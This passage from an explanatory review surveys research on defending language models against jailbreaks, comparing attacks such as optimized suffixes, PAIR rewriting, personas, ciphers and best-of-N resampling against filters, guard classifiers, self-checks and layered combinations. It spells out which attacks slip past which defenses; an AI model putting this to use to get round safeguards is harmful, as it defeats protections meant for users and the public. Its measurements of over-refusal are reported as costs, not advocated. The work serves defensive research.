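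Astra did better than earlier models on both tests, and OpenAI calls the multi-turn result promising evidence of generalization. A model succeeded at a given budget only if it withstood every attempt. In a separate announcement, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The fixed prompts probably exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI generated them to defeat older models. A new attacker may also work at the same linguistic level as the old one. If two programs with different designs both rely on role-play, success against the second would show only that training carries over from one story to another. A more informative test would leave every example at one level, such as all ciphers, out of training and report the results for that level separately.

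OpenAI uses similar adversarial training against prompt injection, with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's test, the model resisted instructions hidden in outside content 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell by about 94%. Astra was also less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests, which is evidence that it doesn't resist attacks only by refusing more.

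Refusals don't always carry over to the next version of a model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that, with the biology classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading screening, unlike an earlier GPT-6 Astra variant without classifiers. SecureBio told OpenAI on October 30 and by November 6 had an updated variant that refused every request in the benchmark. Variants with the full safeguards refused throughout. Because the benchmark prompted the repair, the updated variant's perfect result is weak evidence of how it would respond to rewordings of the same requests.

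Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is less useful for judging safety training. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards around it, so the classifiers could largely explain the lack of a critical jailbreak.

### Do different jailbreaks fail at the same point inside the model?

If every jailbreak weakens the same internal signal, one well-designed training method could protect against all of them. Coalson and Hong found some evidence for a shared signal, since all six of their attacks reduced the activity of the refusal direction, by as much as 83%. A suffix and a persuasive story therefore have a similar effect inside the model, even though they have almost nothing in common as language.

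But different attacks could weaken the refusal signal for different reasons. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found that optimized suffixes suppress the model's representation of the instruction. The suffix dominates the information that reaches the last few tokens before the answer, so the model has less information about the request when it starts to respond. A false role could instead leave the request clear but change how the model weighs it.

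A defense that strengthens the signal might stop either attack, but one that restores the lost information, for example by damaging the suffix, would help only with the first. This may be why linguistic level matters much more for preprocessing than for some kinds of safety training.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) disputes the idea that jailbreaks work mainly by suppressing safety features. In 30 pairs of prompts on Llama 2, success correlated with changes in the paths that information took through the model (r = 0.461, p = 0.010), but not significantly with suppression. However, only four of the attacks (13.3%) succeeded, so one or two different outcomes could change the result considerably.

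*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that a jailbreak that works on one model is more likely to work on another if the two represent text in similar ways. It concludes that the flaw is more fundamental than a failure of safety training to generalize, and recommends external safeguards. But the paper studies transfer of the same prompt between models, so it doesn't establish whether different kinds of prompt exploit the same weakness in one model.

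Fail-closed alignment is a useful test of the single-signal explanation because it creates more than one signal. In the trained Llama 3 model, five of the ten directions were active on harmful requests. GCG weakened each of these five by 10–15%. AutoDAN and PAIR weakened the first two by more than half and the other three by 25–45%. No attack eliminated all five, which may explain why the model kept refusing.

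That explanation is probably incomplete. When Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions at once, the model still answered only 1% of plain harmful requests, so it must also have been refusing in some way the directions don't capture. They suggest that later rounds of training may have produced nonlinear mechanisms. An attack designed to suppress all the known directions would be a harder test than the standard ones, but it might still fail.

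The limits of a single internal defense are clearer when the kind of harm changes. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026) studied physical jailbreaks, which are instructions that sound safe but would be dangerous to carry out. In three small models, a probe trained on textual jailbreaks caught only 20–38% of physical ones. Probes trained separately on the two types learned directions 71–77° apart, where 90° would mean no overlap. Using both signals raised detection of physical jailbreaks to 77–87%, but the combined detector also flagged 13–18% of safe tasks.

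## Can defenses for different levels be combined?

An attack on a system with several defenses has to get past all of them, so a combination should stop more attacks than any one defense alone. How many more depends on whether the defenses miss the same attacks.

Suppose a publisher's assistant has two defenses, and each misses 10% of attempts to get a novel's ending. If their misses are independent, 10% of 10%, or 1%, gets past both. If they miss exactly the same attempts, 10% still gets through and the extra defense adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that also covers the cases in between:

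P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If both rates are 10%, the combined miss rate is 1% + 9% × ρ, so 5.5% of attacks get through when the correlation is 0.5.

False alarms add up when defenses are combined, because a message is refused if any one of them flags it. If two defenses each refuse 5% of harmless requests, together they refuse 10% when they flag different requests, 9.75% when their errors are independent, and 5% when they flag the same requests. Six independent defenses at 5% each would refuse more than a quarter of harmless requests.

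Ideally, two defenses would miss different attacks but raise false alarms on the same harmless requests. Defenses for different levels probably miss different attacks, but their false alarms are likely to differ too. A perplexity filter flags code and very short messages, while a guard model may flag an honest question about poisons.

Averages over many attacks can also make a combination look safer than it is. Suppose half of all attacks use a gibberish suffix and half use a false story. A perplexity filter stops every suffix but no stories, and a guard model stops half of the suffixes and 90% of the stories. Overall, the filter misses 50% of attacks and the guard model misses 30%, but 5% get past both, which is better than the 15% expected if their misses were independent. But an attacker who sends only stories succeeds 10% of the time, because the filter stops none of them.

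### Tests of combined defenses

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, ran the broadest test of combinations. (Their framework is unrelated to the prompt-injection defense also called CASCADE.) They chose five effective attacks from a pool of 19 and tested 15 defenses, alone and in combination. An attack counted as successful on a request if any attempt worked within a fixed budget of between five and 80 attempts.

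Combining helped, though less than independence would predict. As checks on the answer, Llama Guard and WildGuard cut attack success by 67.0% and 70.8% separately and by 83.7% together. Independent misses would have given a cut of roughly 90%. Luo and Han recommend three combinations:

| Combination | Cut in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay | Borderline harmless requests blocked |
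|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards | 86.7% | −9.6% | None | 1.2% |
| Two input guards, two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s | 8.0% |
| Two input guards, a safety reminder, three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s | 7.6% |

The last column is for GPT-5.4-mini, which blocked none of these requests without the defenses. The attack results come from two older models, but the combinations also cut attack success on GPT-5.4-mini, by 90% to 100%. However, Luo and Han selected attacks for their success against undefended models. They acknowledge that this could leave out attacks aimed at particular defenses, so the results are closer to a best case.

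An earlier study shows which attacks tend to survive. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, tested eight defenses separately and all at once, on up to nine models that are now old:

| Attack | No added defense | Best single defense | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular persona | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Optimized suffix (GCG) | 57% | 9% | 2% |
| Translation into Zulu | 30% | 4% | 4% |
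| Fluent rewriting (PAIR) | 64% | 33% | 16% |
| Splitting and rewording | 63% | 41% | 36% |

Against personas and translation, one suitable defense worked as well as eight combined. Combining defenses helped most against PAIR, where it cut the attack's success rate to half of what it was with the best single defense. The remaining rates of 16% and 36% probably overstate the danger, because the models answered 42% of the study's questions without any attack. Many of those questions concerned mild rule violations, such as political campaigning.

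The defense that stopped the Zulu requests was a perplexity filter, which presumably reacted to the language and would also block harmless requests in Zulu. Chu and colleagues tested defenses only against attacks, so their study doesn't show how many harmless requests eight defenses would block.

### When the attacker adapts to each defense

Alotaibi and Ahmed got much less favorable results with a fluent attack they adapted to each defense. They protected Vicuna, whose safety training is weak, with seven defenses: a perplexity filter, a statistical check for odd tokens, two probes, a guard model, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a vote over copies of the prompt with typos.

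Without a defense, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests. The guard cut this to 3% and the vote to 65%, but the other five defenses made no measurable difference. The vote and those five together still let through 57%, only slightly better than the vote alone. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member.

Separate tests of the six defenses had suggested a lower figure of 47%, the share of requests for which the attack beat every defense individually. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to interactions between the defenses, but chance could explain much of it. An attack that fails in one run may succeed in the next, so requiring success in six separate runs gives too low a figure even if the defenses do nothing. The same method predicted 65% for a pair of filters that blocked none of the fluent prompts when tested separately, and the measured rate for that pair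 was 72%.

Interactions between defenses clearly did matter for false alarms. The full set of seven refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 8 for the undefended model. When the defenses were tested separately, 60 of the 100 requests were refused by at least one of them, so the combination refused 23 that no single defense had. Two of the defenses change how the assistant answers, and together they can cause refusals that neither causes by itself. Developers therefore need to test the assembled system on harmless requests, since adding up separate false-alarm rates can miss a large share of the false alarms.

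The guard also did worse against a language model that rewrote its own prompts, letting through 19% rather than 3%, even though that attacker had about a thirtieth of the search budget. A ranking of defenses based on one kind of attack may not hold for another.

### Putting the layers in order

Canonicalization should come before classification because a guard may detect "ending" but miss "3nd1ng". The prompt-injection defense that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited uses this order.

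A perplexity filter needs to run before any rewriting, because paraphrasing would remove the gibberish it is meant to detect. A sensible arrangement is to run the filter on the original message, then give a cleaned copy to the guard and preferably to the assistant as well. If the assistant gets the original, it may decode a disguised request that the cleaning step garbled for the guard.

Running light checks first saves compute, as in Anthropic's two-stage classifier. But a heavier check is worthwhile only if it changes enough decisions. In the prompt-injection audit, a language model reviewed 32.6% of requests, taking 2.5 seconds each. It turned 1,492 referrals to a human reviewer into refusals, but earlier layers had already flagged every request it flagged.

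The drawbacks of layers are also easy to understate if referrals aren't counted. Without the language model, that defense had a false-alarm rate of 1.51% when only refusals were counted and 11.70% when referrals were included. It referred 68.5% of the test messages to a person, far more than most services could review.

### DoubtProbe: checking structure and meaning

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DOUBTPROBE*, designed a defense in June 2026 that combines a check for manipulated structure with a check on meaning. It uses a language model in several separate calls:

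1. One call turns the message into a structured summary of the task, the pieces of content and any procedure for assembling them. It makes no judgment about safety.
2. Another call rebuilds the request from the summary alone.
3. A comparison step looks for important content that the original has but the summary or rebuilt request lacks.
4. A separate audit judges whether the request is harmful.
5. The system blocks the message if either the comparison or the audit objects.

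The rebuilding step can't restore anything that the summary left out. Suppose a reader hides a request for the novel's ending in pieces of a word puzzle. The summary may describe only a puzzle, and the rebuilt request will then lack the hidden question. If the reader instead claims to be the editor, the summary can preserve her whole message, so the comparison shows no mismatch and her claim has to be judged in the audit.

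The team tested DoubtProbe with Qwen2.5-72B on 3,672 harmful prompts. They also ran each check by itself:

| Test | No defense | Structure only | Audit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized and searched prompts | 26.3% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Requests hidden in code or ciphers | 15.2% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| Fluent rewriting (PAIR) | 45.1% | 34.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Personas | 42.8% | 42.3% | 32.6% | 24.9% |
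| Harmless requests refused | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.9% |

The first four rows show attack success rates. The structural check did best on hidden requests and the audit did best on fluent ones, which supports using separate defenses for form and meaning. Persona attacks remained the main gap.

The full system does better against personas than two independent verdicts should. The structural check by itself lowered the success rate by only half a percentage point, so adding it to the audit should have barely changed the audit's 32.6%. The full system probably does better because its audit also receives the rebuilt request, which may make the aim clearer, though random variation could have contributed too. When the team merged the audit into the comparison step, the average attack success rate rose from 3.3% to 4.8%, so keeping the judgments separate seems to help.

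DoubtProbe added about 5% to response time, an estimate based on only ten prompts. The delay is small because the checks run while the assistant is writing, but each message still needs four extra calls to a large model, and users can't see any of the answer until the checks finish. In the comparison with other defenses, SmoothLLM refused 96% of harmless requests and Llama Guard 3 refused 81%. These rates are so high that the team may have set up those defenses incorrectly, which makes the comparison less convincing.

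Yin and colleagues also tested the full system against three automated attacks that could revise their prompts. Two of them succeeded on 4% and 10% of 100 requests. AutoDAN, which writes fluent prompts, succeeded on 22%, so the remaining weakness again seems to be in meaning and framing.

### Self-checks, classifiers and repeated attempts

A system can also combine defenses by having the assistant judge a request before answering it and using a separate classifier as well. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) compared these two defenses. On Llama 3.1 8B, the self-check failed mainly because of how an attack disguised the request, while the classifier failed mainly because of variation between attempts, so which defense looked better depended on the attack.

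Best-of-N attacks send many randomly varied versions of a request and need only one to work, so a defense's record on single attempts can be misleading. On Gemma 2 9B, the self-check stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the classifier stopped 95.6%. After 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, 12 requests got past the self-check and 10 got past the classifier.

Part of the problem is that the self-check and the answer come from the same randomly sampled text, so an attacker can resend an identical message and get a new verdict. A classifier with no randomness always gives the same text the same verdict, so the attacker has to change the message.

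Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by switching off random sampling in the assistant. The table shows how many of 100 requests got through at least once in 100 attempts:

| Defense | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 → 83 | 97 → 74 |
| Self-check within the answer | 59 → 16 | 12 → 0 |
| Check by a separate model | 21 → 13 | 21 → 17 |

Turning off sampling helped the self-check much more than it helped the undefended model. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise developers to screen requests in a separate, deterministic call. They did not measure how much delay or compute this adds, or how many harmless requests it would refuse. Their advice doesn't justify preferring a separate check on every model, since the self-check let fewer requests through on Gemma even with sampling on.

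A fixed verdict gives no protection against attempts that vary the text. Canonicalization would solve this if it reduced all the variants to one message, but the version that Zhang and colleagues built left all 100 variants of each request distinct. It unified character forms, letter case and spacing, but the variants also differed in other ways. Developers should measure how many variants a canonicalizer merges.

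Using a self-check and a classifier together is promising because each stopped some attacks that got past the other. Nobody has tested the pair on attacks that combine both factors, which got past each defense when it was used alone.

### Attackers who change level

The main objection to layering defenses is that an attacker can move to whichever level is least defended. If the defender blocks odd characters and gibberish, the attacker can put the request in a story instead. Adaptive attackers beat most of the single defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested. In published tests they have also got through layered systems, although *STACK* (2025) found that layers still gave partial protection.

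Defenders can reply that even beatable layers are useful because they can slow attacks and give a company more chances to notice them. Suppose each failed attempt has a 10% chance of triggering a review, independently of the others. If an attacker fails 50 times while looking for a weakness, the chance that none of those attempts triggers a review is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

Some evidence suggests that safeguards make attacks take longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its testers need to find a universal jailbreak. The testers eventually broke every system, but the institute's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time needed rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, or about 40-fold. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, gives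 figures of ten minutes and seven hours, six months apart. Both sources are probably describing the same comparison, so the talk is not independent confirmation.

The gains were uneven. Davies reports that it took about five hours to break safeguards against biological misuse, but ten minutes for other harmful content. He also reports that the latest models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours to break. He attributes the improvement to companies' investment in protecting against particular kinds of misuse. General capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

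These figures support the claim that safeguards can delay attackers, but they don't separate the effect of layers from that of better safety training. Anthropic's tests of its exchange classifier come closer to doing so. It took longer to defeat than the earlier pair, but only a handful of attacks succeeded. Delay is useful only if someone monitors the attempts. An attacker may practice on another model or spread the work over many accounts, and anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with people who did none of the work.

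### Defenses by level

The table lists the best-supported defense at each level, though the evidence for some levels is limited. The drawbacks were measured on different models and with different tests, so they are only roughly comparable across rows.

| Level | Defense with the best evidence | Known gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal, in text | Restore standard characters, then classify; few tests isolate the benefit | Variants that no fixed rule reverses | Little compute, but can damage mathematics and some scripts |
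| Signal, in speech | Noise removal, against optimized noise | Tone of voice, and attacks in the words | Transcription errors rise from 2.6% to 3.4% |
| Orthographic: codes and misspellings | Safety training on a model that can read the disguise | Codes the training didn't cover; encoded answers | Depends on the training; often more refusals of borderline requests |
| Orthographic: optimized suffixes | Perplexity filter | Fluent attacks | One pass through a small model; false alarms on code, short messages and rarer languages |
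| Lexical | Classifier that reads the prompt and answer together | Substitute words that it can't interpret | About 1% more compute with a probe screening first; refuses 0.05% of real traffic |
| Morphosyntactic | Safety examples in many grammatical forms | Forms left out of training; plain commands may become less safe | In one older model, borderline refusals rose from 3% to 22% |
| Semantic | Safety training against changes to internal activations | Few tests isolate this level | With one method, borderline refusals rose from 7.6% to 20.4% |
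| Pragmatic: content almost nobody should get | Classifier that reads the prompt and answer together | Disguised answers, and partial help that looks harmless | Same as for the lexical level |
| Pragmatic: content that depends on who asks | Verified accounts; supported by reasoning more than experiments | Shared or stolen logins; honest users without access | Staff time, delay and less privacy |
| Discourse | Classifier that reads each answer with the conversation | Harm spread over answers that each look acceptable | Same as for the lexical level |
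| Any level, with repeated attempts | Separate check with a fixed verdict | Attempts that vary the text | Delay, compute and benign refusals not yet measured |
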